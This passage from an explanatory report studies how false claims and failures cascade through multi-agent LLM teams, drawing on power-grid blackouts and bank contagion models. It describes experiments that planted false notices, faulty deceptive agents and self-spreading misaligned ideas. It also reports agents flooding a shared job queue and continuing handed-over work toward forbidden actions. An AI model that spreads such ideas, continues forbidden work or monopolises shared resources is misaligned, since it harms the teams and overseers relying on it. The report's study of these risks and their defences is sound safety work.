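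Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor. They note that β and δ are constant in the model, although real agents vary with role, task and time. They also note that a yes-or-no record of adoption misses agents that partly accept a claim.

### One false notice in six systems

The same study contains more direct evidence that does not depend on the model. Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents with six widely used frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh. In each team, the agent that started the work had a false notice in its instructions, a plausible but outdated message that a data source had moved.

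In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did, with wide variation between runs. The teams' reviewers or quality checkers did not reliably stop the spread. In chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In stars, the number of agents relying on it jumped as soon as the hub adopted it, and in meshes, nearly every agent had it within three steps.

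These figures are better evidence of how a false claim spreads than of how often one arises. The claim was planted in the first agent's standing instructions, which a language model is supposed to follow, so that agent was almost certain to adopt it. The teams were also very small, and in a chain of four agents the claim has to be passed on only three times.

Xie and colleagues then varied which agent first received the false notice in the two star-shaped systems, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the hub received it, 100% of the team adopted it in both systems. When an outer agent received it, 9.7% of the team adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

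The model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. In a star with three outer agents, it gives a seed at the hub about 1.7 times as much early influence as a seed at an outer agent, while the observed ratios were about 10 and 6. At the star's fitted adoption rate of 0.67, the model also implies a 96% probability that a hub that keeps hearing the claim from one outer agent will adopt it within three rounds. The adoption rate most likely depends on who is speaking. An outer agent treats the hub's message as an assignment, while the hub treats an outer agent's message as one report among several.

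Part of the gap may come from the false notice never entering the conversation, and not from the hub's judgment. One agent in a team of four is 25% of the team, so if the percentages are shares of agents, as in the rest of the study, the outer agent that received the notice often failed to use it even in its own work, or never got a turn. LangGraph's hub activates one worker at a time and may not call on the one with the notice.

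Claims presented as authoritative also spread far more than claims stated plainly. This fits the idea that β measures deference as well as exposure.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a workflow, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work had accumulated, respectively. The argument is plausible, since a late correction to the parcel count also requires correcting budgets and lorry prices. But this measure would rise with delay even if late corrections were as easy as early ones, so it shows how much work needs correcting, not how strongly the agents resist correction. Their remedy traces each claim to its origin and blocks those that conflict with confirmed ones, to try to stop errors before that work accumulates.

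### Why a hierarchy can look safe

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models that are now old. Two were linear, with each agent passing work to the next; two were flat, with agents talking back and forth as equals; and two were hierarchical, with a higher-level agent over several others. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better.

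In each system, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty without telling the rest. They either rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make subtle mistakes while seeming to do its job, or left the agent unchanged and corrupted its outgoing messages, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones.

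Xie and colleagues found hubs to be the most dangerous place for a fault, and a hierarchy has a hub. This is consistent with Huang's finding because the agent that gave the final answer in each of Huang's hierarchical systems was sound. The faulty agent was one of two debaters arguing before a judge in one system, and a solver whose work a critic reviewed in the other. Xie's test of a faulty outer agent was similar, and the fault also did little damage there.

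Huang and colleagues tested faulty agents that hand out work, but not in the hierarchical systems. In Camel, a flat system, the code score was 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the agent carrying out the instructions was. In MetaGPT, a linear system, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In both systems, the score was four to five points lower when the higher-level agent was the faulty one. Neither study tested a faulty judge in a system like the debate, so it is unknown how badly such a hierarchy fails when the agent at the top is faulty.

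Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. If so, the resilience depends as much on having several answers as on the hierarchy. An orchestrator whose workers each do a different job has no such answers to compare. The warehouse team has this weakness because only one agent looked up the parcel count.

Errors also did more harm when they were hard to see, so logic errors in code hurt results more than syntax errors. In three systems, raising the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the result, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for a correction. Sometimes an inserted error even raised a team's score above normal, because another agent sent the code back and the repair also fixed an older, unnoticed error. But when faulty code carried a comment saying that someone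 had fixed the bug, agents that had caught the error without the comment approved the code.

### Challenging and inspecting messages

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's role description allowing it to question what others send. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects errors before other agents read them. In the model's terms, the Inspector lowers the adoption rate because fewer false claims arrive intact. The Challenger can also lower the adoption rate, and it can raise the correction rate when an objection makes the sender revise its work.

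They tested both on one of the linear systems, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester write programs. These are the scores out of 100:

| Remedy | No faulty agent | Faulty role description | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

A faulty role description lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them, the maximum recovery of 96.4% that Huang and colleagues report. For corrupted messages, the recovery was 93%. The Challenger alone achieved most of the recovery without adding an agent, so these agents could evidently find many of the errors but did not look for them until their role allowed it.

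Code is a favourable case because a reader can check a short program from the program alone, but can't check a bare parcel count that way. An Inspector also adds a structural risk, because it reads and may rewrite every message, which makes it a hub. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector.

### When the first agent in line is wrong

In a short pipeline, researchers can trace a mistake from one agent to the next. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, set up a planner that proposes an answer, an executor that sees this answer and solves the problem, and a critic that reviews both. The multiple-choice questions came from PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (school and university entrance exams). At each step, Barrak recorded whether an agent corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

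Barrak found that most lasting errors began with the planner. Repairs were uncommon: depending on the model and role, repair rates ran from 1.3% to 10.0%. Harm rates were lower still, from 0.25% to 1.9%. A low repair rate can also mean that the planner left little to repair, so it helps to compare the planner's error rate with that of the finished pipeline. Barrak's figures allow this for pipelines in which GPT-4o was the planner:

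| Question set | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in all three roles | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o then Claude Sonnet then Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| LogiQA | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| AGIEval | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |

On two of the three sets, three copies of GPT-4o were wrong exactly as often as their planner, so the two later stages brought no net improvement. When other, generally stronger models filled the later roles, they corrected most of the planner's errors on two sets and about a third on LogiQA. Whether an error survives therefore depends heavily on the agents that receive it.

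The results for the three copies look like deference, but a common-cause failure could also explain them. Barrak's method attributes any uncorrected first-stage error to the planner, even if the executor would have made the same error alone. He also did not test the executor with a corrected answer.

### Evidence that spread is easy to stop

The strongest evidence for scepticism comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that include a call to pass them on. The researchers placed these ideas in teams of six coding agents and in chains of agents that met briefly in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. The ideas ranged from harmless enthusiasms to harmful goals, and the researchers had refined them over many trials to spread well.

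Even so, the spread was easily disrupted. Adoption was low when the first carrier could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Some models were immune, though ability alone did not predict which. Ideas spread less among agents with tasks to do than among idle ones, largely because carriers focused on their tasks and failed to pass the idea on. Ideas also changed as agents retold them, often becoming milder. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it nearly immune, and warned agents often talked carriers out of the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

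They also give the rule of thumb that an idea tends to spread exponentially when carriers meet more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that each meeting passes it on. This is close to the condition of Xie and colleagues. In a full mesh where each carrier holds a claim for only one round, δ is 1 and their condition becomes β(*n* − 1) > 1, so each agent must be connected to more than 1/β others. At an adoption rate of 10%, that means more than ten.

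In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reads the study as showing that spread between agents is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that ideas devised for an experiment may differ from those that would arise and spread in real groups of agents, so the result could be too reassuring.

Other defences have worked less well. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an AI auditor only reduced the spread of misaligned goals from 71% to 34%. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that repeating an agent's standing instructions did not stop bad behaviour from spreading between models and often made it worse.

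The warning also might not protect the warehouse team. Agents can recognise an idea that comes with an instruction to repeat it, and several models refused to pass one on for that reason. But each agent would repeat a wrong parcel count because the next task needs a number, and a general warning about contagious ideas would not help it notice that the number was wrong. The study by Xie and colleagues is closer to this case, and the false notice in that study usually reached every agent.

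An agent that behaves well when it works alone may still continue harmful work that it receives from another agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often agents start a harmful course of action from how often they continue one. Across four models at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over work that was already heading towards a forbidden action. Testing single agents on clean tasks therefore measures how often seeds arise but gives almost no information about β. However, these agents received the unsafe work as the earlier part of a session that they were to continue, which may influence them more than a colleague's message would. Wu and colleagues studied only this one handover and say that they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

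## What power-grid models add: failure by overload

In the models so far, one agent harms another by passing on something false. An agent can also fail because another agent's failure leaves it with more work than it can handle. This kind of failure doesn't require the argument's first premise, since an overloaded agent need not have believed or obeyed anyone. Engineers know it best from power grids, where cascades are the usual cause of large blackouts.

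### The blackout of August 2003

A transmission line can safely carry only so much current. If the current exceeds that limit, a relay acts as a circuit breaker and disconnects, or "trips", the line. Its power then moves to other lines, in proportions that depend on the physics of the circuit. If this pushes another line over its limit, that line trips too, leaving even fewer lines to carry the power.

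On 14 August 2003, a cascade of this kind blacked out an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The trouble started on the northern Ohio network of a company called FirstEnergy. Its alarm software stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not realise. From 15:05, three main lines tripped one after another because they had sagged into overgrown trees, though none was over its rated limit. Each loss put more current on the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller lines in the area began to fail as well.

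At 16:05:57 another main line tripped, this time without touching a tree. Its relay was set to detect short circuits, which cause high current and low voltage. The overloaded grid now had both, so the relay disconnected a line that had no fault. Other relays in Ohio and Michigan did the same, and in less than five minutes the north-eastern grid began to break into separate islands. The relays protected individual lines from damage, but each disconnection shifted load onto the remaining lines.

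FirstEnergy's alarm software sent out nothing false, but the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that their lines were in service, and gave too little weight to phone calls from neighbouring companies that had noticed problems. The warehouse agent made a similar mistake when it dismissed the trade article. An orchestrator that takes a monitoring agent's silence to mean that nothing is wrong could be misled in the same way, unless the monitor also has to report regularly that it is still running.

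### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 because of rising voltage. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises. Other generators then disconnect to prevent damage, and the voltage rises further.

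ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, shows how the cascade accelerated. At 12:32:57 a region around Granada lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and one second after that another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were out.

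The Spanish grid had very little margin for rising voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage. Some disconnected before that point because their settings were wrong. Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to do this by hand and ran out of time.

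Automatic defences also activated as designed but failed to stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when generation falls short, which corrects a falling frequency, but they could not correct a voltage that was too high. The devices that cut the links to France did work, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits them with keeping the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe.

In this cascade, the failed generators harmed the others mainly by worsening a condition they all shared. Agents share conditions too, such as the length of a job queue or a limit on requests to a tool. The failure of the Spanish defences is also a warning for designers of agent systems, because a safeguard that looks only for false claims would miss a dangerous rise in requests.

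### The CASCADE model

*A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) describes CASCADE, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its "load" can be anything that brings a component closer to failure, so the model can represent rising voltage as well as overloaded lines.

Each of *n* components starts with a random load, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fails if its load exceeds 1. A disturbance adds an amount *d* to every load. Each component that fails adds *p* to the load of every other component, which may cause more failures. The process repeats until a round passes without any.

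An earlier paper, *A probabilistic loading-dependent model of cascading failure and possible implications for blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2003), gives an example with five components. It uses larger numbers for convenience. Components fail when their load exceeds 9.5, the disturbance adds 3 to the load, and each failure adds 1.

| Stage | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
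|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting load | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Disturbance adds 3 | 11, fails | 9 | 10, fails | 7 | 4 |
| Two failures add 2 | | 11, fails | | 9 | 6 |
| One failure adds 1 | | | | 10, fails | 7 |
| One failure adds 1 | | | | | 8 |

Components 2 and 4 survived the disturbance itself and failed only because others had failed.

In the version with loads from 0 to 1, a small extra load *p* pushes any given component over its limit with a probability of about *p*. One failure therefore directly causes about *np* others, each of those causes about *np* more, and so on. The average total per initial failure is

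1 + np + (np)² + … = 1 / (1 − np)

With 100 components, this gives 2 failures when *p* is 0.005 and 10 when *p* is 0.009. But Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, derive this approximation for very large systems. In a system of 100, each new failure leaves fewer components that can still fail, so the exact average is

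1 + (n−1)p + (n−1)(n−2)p² + …

This gives 2.0 for the smaller value of *p* but only 6.7 for the larger one. The approximation is good for small cascades but overestimates large ones.

The critical point is at *np* = 1, where each failure causes one more on average. Dobson and colleagues illustrated the change by raising the average load on 1,000 components while keeping the size of the disturbance and the load from each failure fixed:

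| Average load, as a share of the limit | np | Chance that none fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2 | 14% | 80% |

Raising the load from 80% to 90% makes the system only an eighth more productive, but it turns total collapse from a remote possibility into the most likely outcome. At 90%, a cascade either stops early or spreads to the whole system. Keeping *np* safely below 1 prevents this, but, as Dobson and colleagues point out, it means always running the system below full capacity.

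Near the critical point, small failures also give little warning of large ones. The probability that exactly *r* components fail is proportional to *r* to the power −1.5, so a cascade of 100 failures is only about 32 times rarer than one of 10. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the larger cascade does ten times as much harm, so it contributes nearly a third as much to the expected harm as the smaller one. North American blackout records show a similar pattern, with an exponent between −1 and −2.

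CASCADE assumes that all components are identical, which is true of few real networks. Lehmann and Bernasconi (2009), in *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation*, note that a failed component in CASCADE adds the same load to the others regardless of how much it was carrying, and they propose models without this assumption. The assumption matters for a team with an orchestrator. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reviews a model of networks in which some nodes have far more connections than others. In this model, a random failure usually causes no cascade, but the failure of the most heavily loaded node does.

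*Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) extends the model to failures that add load to only a random sample of the other components. If the sample has *k* components, one failure directly causes about *kp* others. In a team of a hundred agents where each failure affects only five others, the critical value of *p* would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.2.

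### How agents become overloaded

When an agent stops, the others may have to take over its work. Suppose each of the ten warehouse agents is busy 85% of the time, and the orchestrator shares out lost work equally. If one agent stops, the remaining nine are busy 94% of the time. If a second stops, the remaining eight would have to be busy 106% of the time, so the team falls behind. In general, a team of *n* equally busy agents can lose *k* of them and still keep up if each is busy no more than 1 − *k*/*n* of the time.

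An agent that returns bad results can create more work for the other agents than one that stops. They have to redo its tasks and find out which of its earlier results they can still use. If the first agent's parcel count proves wrong, someone must check everything else it reported.

Unlike a power line, which trips when overloaded, an agent with too much to do may miss a deadline or skip checks to meet it. Skipping checks would raise the adoption rate β, so overload could help a false claim spread. This is plausible but uncertain, and workload may also have the opposite effect, since busy agents spread ideas less than idle ones in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

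Repeated requests can keep an overload going after its cause has ended. Suppose a shared tool can answer 100 requests a minute and a team normally sends 90. A fault slows the tool to 80 requests a minute for two minutes, and for every unanswered request the agents send two extra requests in the next minute, on top of their usual 90. In the first minute 10 requests go unanswered, so the agents send 110 in the second. That leaves 30 unanswered, so they send 150 in the third. The tool is now back to normal, but it can answer only 100 of the 150, so the agents send 190 in the fourth. The excess keeps growing until someone makes the agents stop or wait longer between attempts.

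### The job-queue experiment

The job queues that Anthropic's agents flooded are an extreme case of overload. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that submitted their jobs to the system 30 times a second. The system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

The result shows overload but not deference, because no agent had to believe another agent's claim, follow its request or copy its choice. Each had its own reason to keep sending requests, and the requests interfered with one another because they all went to the same place. Since Anthropic attributes the flooding to the agents' similarity, the episode resembles a common-cause failure.

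Whether it was also a cascade depends on how the flooding developed. If agents asked occasionally at first and more often as rejections mounted, each failed request made further failures more likely, as in the example of the shared tool. If they all asked 30 times a second from the start, there was no initial failure to spread. Anthropic gives only the totals, which are consistent with either possibility.

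Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, and says the forum's success would depend on how willing the agents are to cooperate. The forum could reduce overload but could also give false claims a new way to spread. A fixed limit on how often each agent may make requests would avoid that risk, but could leave capacity idle when few agents need it.

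### Agents and tools that depend on each other

A power grid needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node in one network needs a particular partner in the other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main connected part of its own network. When nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second therefore fail too. This may cut off other nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail.

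Such a pair of networks is much more fragile than either would be alone. A single large network with randomly placed links stays connected if its nodes average more than one link each, while the threshold for two interdependent networks is about 2.45.

With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart only after losing a random 75% of its nodes, while an interdependent pair collapses when a random 39% of the nodes in one network fail. A single network shrinks gradually, but the pair collapses abruptly. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work together, and a little more damage reduces this to almost none.

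Hubs help a single network stay connected after random failures, because few of the failures are likely to hit a hub. They become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Similarly, an orchestrator connected to a hundred agents could stop because it can't log in to one file server.

The Iberian blackout was a small example of such dependence. Many companies had to communicate to restore the grid, but voice communication failed at some local network operators and power stations, which slowed the work. Power Magazine reports that the investigators recommended communication equipment that can work for at least 24 hours during a blackout.

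The model applies to agents only if the dependence runs both ways. Most agents rely on tools and on a company that runs their model, but these don't usually rely on the agents. If a shared tool fails and ten agents stop, that is a common-cause failure. Dependence can run both ways when agents maintain the systems they use. If one agent's job is to restart the file server, and it needs a file on that server to do so, neither can recover without outside help. Buldyrev and colleagues' exact figures are for very large random networks in which every node has a partner and each depends on the other, so they do not give a safe number of links for a team of ten.

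### Where the comparison fails

When an agent fails, the remaining agents divide its work. If one of ten equally busy agents stops, each of the other nine takes on 11% more work. In a team of a hundred, the increase is about 1%, so a larger team can absorb the loss of one member more easily. A larger team does not dilute a false claim in the same way. If one agent in a team of a hundred wrongly reports 40,000 parcels a week, the other 99 can all read the same wrong number.

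In CASCADE, each failure adds the same load *p* to every other component, however many there are, so doubling the number of components doubles *np*. If agents instead divide a failed agent's work among themselves, *p* shrinks as the team grows and *np* stays about the same. The model's result that larger systems are at greater risk applies better to load that falls on each agent in full, such as an alert that everyone must stop and read.

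Power-grid models also leave out persuasion. A line fails because of the current it carries, whereas an agent can examine a claim and reject it. Evidence or a warning may therefore stop a false claim from spreading, but neither gives an overloaded agent more time. Spare capacity prevents overload, but it stops a false claim only if agents use it for checking. The threshold models of bank failures come closer to persuasion because they can represent an agent that resists one colleague but gives in to several.

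Overload is also easier to detect from outside than the spread of a false claim. A tripped line carries no power, and an overloaded agent leaves a growing queue. But an agent that has adopted a false parcel count can keep working at its normal speed, so measuring its workload won't reveal the error. Removing an agent to stop a false claim from spreading may also overload the others. In the warehouse team, where everyone is busy 85% of the time, the remaining agents could take over the work of one removed agent, but not of two.

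## What bank contagion models add: thresholds and the effect of more links

A bank may survive the default of one borrower but fail after a second defaults, just as an agent may resist one colleague but give in to several. In models of bank contagion, extra links can also protect a group, which is impossible in the model with adoption rate β and correction rate δ.

### How one bank's default becomes another bank's loss

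Banks lend to one another, so whether a bank can pay its debts depends partly on whether others pay theirs. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to settle all such debts together. Under their rule, as summarised in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks*, a bank pays in full if it can and otherwise pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes each.

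Suppose Bank A owes $60 million to Bank B and $30 million to Bank C, B owes $50 million to C, and C owes $40 million to A. Fraud then destroys $40 million of A's $60 million in outside assets. The payments, in millions of dollars, work out as follows:

| Bank | Outside assets left | Receives from other banks | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 65 | 40 | 40 |

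A can cover only two-thirds of its debts, so B receives $40 million instead of $60 million. This leaves B $5 million short, and it defaults too, although nothing went wrong with its own assets. C receives $15 million less than it was due but can still pay its debts.

The calculation is circular because A's and C's payments depend on each other. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions, and gave an efficient method for finding it.

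The debts between the banks pass the loss along without increasing it. A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. The fraud wipes out A's capital of $10 million and B's of $15 million, and takes $15 million of C's $50 million, which adds up to the original $40 million. In practice, legal costs and hurried sales can add to the damage.

### When one default is enough

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, asked when a single default brings down a creditor. In their model, each bank divides its loans to other banks evenly among *j* borrowers and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. One default therefore costs it 1/*j* of those loans, and it fails if

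capital / loans to other banks < 1/*j*

Suppose a bank has $4 million in capital and $20 million in loans split equally among other banks. If it has four borrowers, one default costs $5 million and the bank fails. If it has eight, one default costs $2.5 million and the bank survives, but a second brings the loss to $5 million and the bank fails.

Having more borrowers thus makes a bank more likely to survive one default, but also more likely to face a second. Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks with these proportions of capital and loans, and counted a run as contagion if more than 5% of the banks defaulted. With an average of three to four borrowers per bank, one random failure caused contagion in about 80% of runs. With an average above eight, contagion occurred in at most five of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed in those runs.

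The Bank of England version of *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) warns that the financial system's survival of fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable sign of its later strength. A well-connected team of agents could build up a similarly misleading record.

### Failure at a threshold

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gives a more general rule, in which an agent fails once the share of its contacts that have failed reaches its threshold, φ. For agents that exchange claims, failing means adopting the false claim. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) shows that Gai and Kapadia's model has the same form, with loans as one-way links. The bank with $4 million in capital and $20 million in loans has a threshold of 0.2.

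When only one agent has failed, it can cause another to fail only if it makes up at least a fraction φ of that agent's contacts. Agents that can fail this way are called "vulnerable" and have at most *K* contacts, where *K* is 1/φ rounded down. If φ is 0.18, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 20% of the total, but an agent with six is not, because one contact is only about 17%.

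A large cascade needs vulnerable agents that are connected to one another. Watts considers a very large network with randomly placed links, in which the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution with mean *z*. Following a random link leads to an agent with *k* contacts with probability proportional to *k*. If that agent is vulnerable, the failure can continue along its *k* − 1 other links. Averaging over all agents gives the expected number of onward links, and a single failure can start a global cascade if this number exceeds 1:

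z · P(Poisson(z) ≤ K − 2) > 1

Three cases show how the threshold and the number of contacts interact:

| Threshold φ | K | Mean contacts z | Expected onward links | Global cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.433 = 1.73 | possible |
| 0.18 | 5 | 6 | 6 × 0.151 = 0.91 | not expected |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.847 = 5.1 | possible |

Raising the average from four contacts to six prevents the cascade because fewer agents then have five or fewer contacts. Agents that defer more readily have a lower φ, however, and if φ falls to 0.10, an average of six is no longer enough. The average would have to reach about 14 contacts to prevent the cascade.

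Just inside the upper limit, global cascades are rare but very large. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts, one trial in 1,000 produced a cascade, which spread to essentially the whole network. The formula puts the limit at about 5.8 contacts, but it is exact only for infinitely large networks. Most starting failures reach only agents that can withstand a single failed contact. But if a failure reaches a connected group of vulnerable agents, that group fails, and the more resistant agents soon have several failed contacts each and fail too.

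Watts also found that mixing thresholds makes a network less stable, since an agent with a low threshold can have many contacts and pass the failure on to all of them. Unequal numbers of contacts make the network more stable against a failure that starts at a random agent, but less so against one that starts at a hub. If the main group of vulnerable agents makes up 5% of the network, a starting agent with *k* contacts has at least one contact in that group with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 19% for an agent with four contacts and 92% for a hub with 50.

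### Spread by a single exposure

In the model with β and δ, a carrier passes on a claim with the same probability regardless of how many non-carriers the recipient also hears from. Under a threshold rule, each contact that has not adopted the claim makes the recipient harder to persuade. Adding links therefore helps a claim spread in the first model but hinders it under a threshold rule.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares infections with threshold cascades in networks where everyone has about the same number of contacts, *z*. An infection spreads widely if its transmission rate, relative to recovery, is above 1/*z*, while a threshold cascade requires the threshold φ to be below 1/*z*. With ten contacts each, both limits are 0.10. Doubling the number of contacts lowers both to 0.05, so infections spread more easily and threshold cascades less easily.

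Whether extra links are safe therefore depends on how agents respond to repetition. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured this by telling a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how many of its ten peers had adopted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. As that number rose, the model's chance of adopting the claim followed an S-shaped curve, as it would under a somewhat blurred threshold. A plausible claim needed three endorsements from peers described as experts, but more than nine from peers described as unreliable. Agents told to be trusting and highly attuned to others adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while agents told to be sceptical never adopted any.

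Depending on its instructions, the same model can behave as if a single exposure were enough or as if it had a high threshold. But each agent in this test had ten peers, so we cannot tell from the results whether it responded to the share that agreed or to the number. When Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated groups of 30 agents, they converted the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the claim into a count out of ten, which assumes that only the share matters.

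That assumption does not hold for Mistral 7B, the small model behind the post-sharing simulations in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28% to 34% of them (about six or seven) had shared it, depending on the post. For an agent with 152 contacts, the range was 8% to 12% (about 12 to 18 contacts). The number needed rises with the number of contacts, but much more slowly than Watts assumed, so extra contacts offer less protection than his model implies.

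Watts's condition still explained one result in those simulations. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for three other political posts. In a sparse network of 1,000 agents with an average of two contacts, only the gun-rights post showed a sudden jump, reaching about 73% of agents when 1.6% shared it at the start. These agents had instructions to maximise engagement, so agents that aim to be accurate may respond differently.

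Evidence from a real network points more towards spread by single exposure. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) analysed 10,323 cascades on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. The chance of adoption rose with the number of exposures, but by less each time, whereas a threshold would make it rise faster. The paper says that this does not fit single-exposure spread either, because that would produce a straight line. But if each exposure has an independent chance of causing adoption, the total also rises by less each time. With a 20% chance per exposure, the total after one, two and three exposures is 20%, 36% and 49%. Agents that adopt readily may also have done so early, leaving the resistant ones to receive most of the later exposures. This could flatten the overall curve even if each agent has a threshold, so the data cannot rule one out.

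### Dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Gai and Kapadia varied the number of links and started each cascade with one failed bank. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi also varied the initial loss, and found that the size of the loss determines whether dense links help.

Suppose ten banks owe one another large, equal amounts, and each would have $1 million left after paying its debts. One bank loses $8 million. Its own $1 million covers part of this, and the other nine banks share the remaining $7 million. Each of the nine loses about $0.78 million and survives. If the first bank had lost $12 million, the other nine would have shared $11 million, or about $1.22 million each, and all nine would have failed.

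The critical loss is the number of banks multiplied by the spare money each has, here $10 million. Dividing the banks into two groups of five, with no debts between the groups, changes the number that default:

| Initial loss | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 1 | 1 |
| $8 million | 1 | 5 |
| $12 million | 10 | 5 |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks in which every bank has the same total loans and debts, and these are large enough. Below the critical loss, linking every bank equally to every other is the most stable arrangement. Above it, this arrangement is among the least stable, and groups with only weak links between them are more stable. In the example, the second group bears none of the loss, and more of it falls on depositors and other creditors outside the banking network.

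The result depends on adding up losses and spare money, and claims do not add up in this way. The nearest equivalent of a small shock may be a claim that most agents can recognise as false. If one of the warehouse agents had reported 40 billion parcels a week, more links would have meant more agents to object. A large shock would then be a claim that no agent in the team can check, and more links would only spread it faster. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, the group went sharply from full adoption to little adoption as claims became less plausible, which fits part of this picture. But the simulations did not test whether denser links help against implausible claims and do harm with plausible ones.

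Groups also have to be fully separate. Banerjee and Moghaddas kept the average number of contacts fixed and found that claims reached 67% of agents on average in a clustered network, where an agent's contacts were often in contact with one another, compared with 43% in a nearly random network. The clustered network was a ring of overlapping neighbourhoods, so an agent could hear the claim from several neighbours at once, and the overlaps carried it to the next neighbourhood.

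### Whether consulting more peers protects agents

A bank that spreads its lending across more borrowers has less at stake with each one. An agent that consults more peers about the parcel count gets a similar benefit only if those peers looked up the count themselves, rather than copying it from the shared plan or saying nothing about it.

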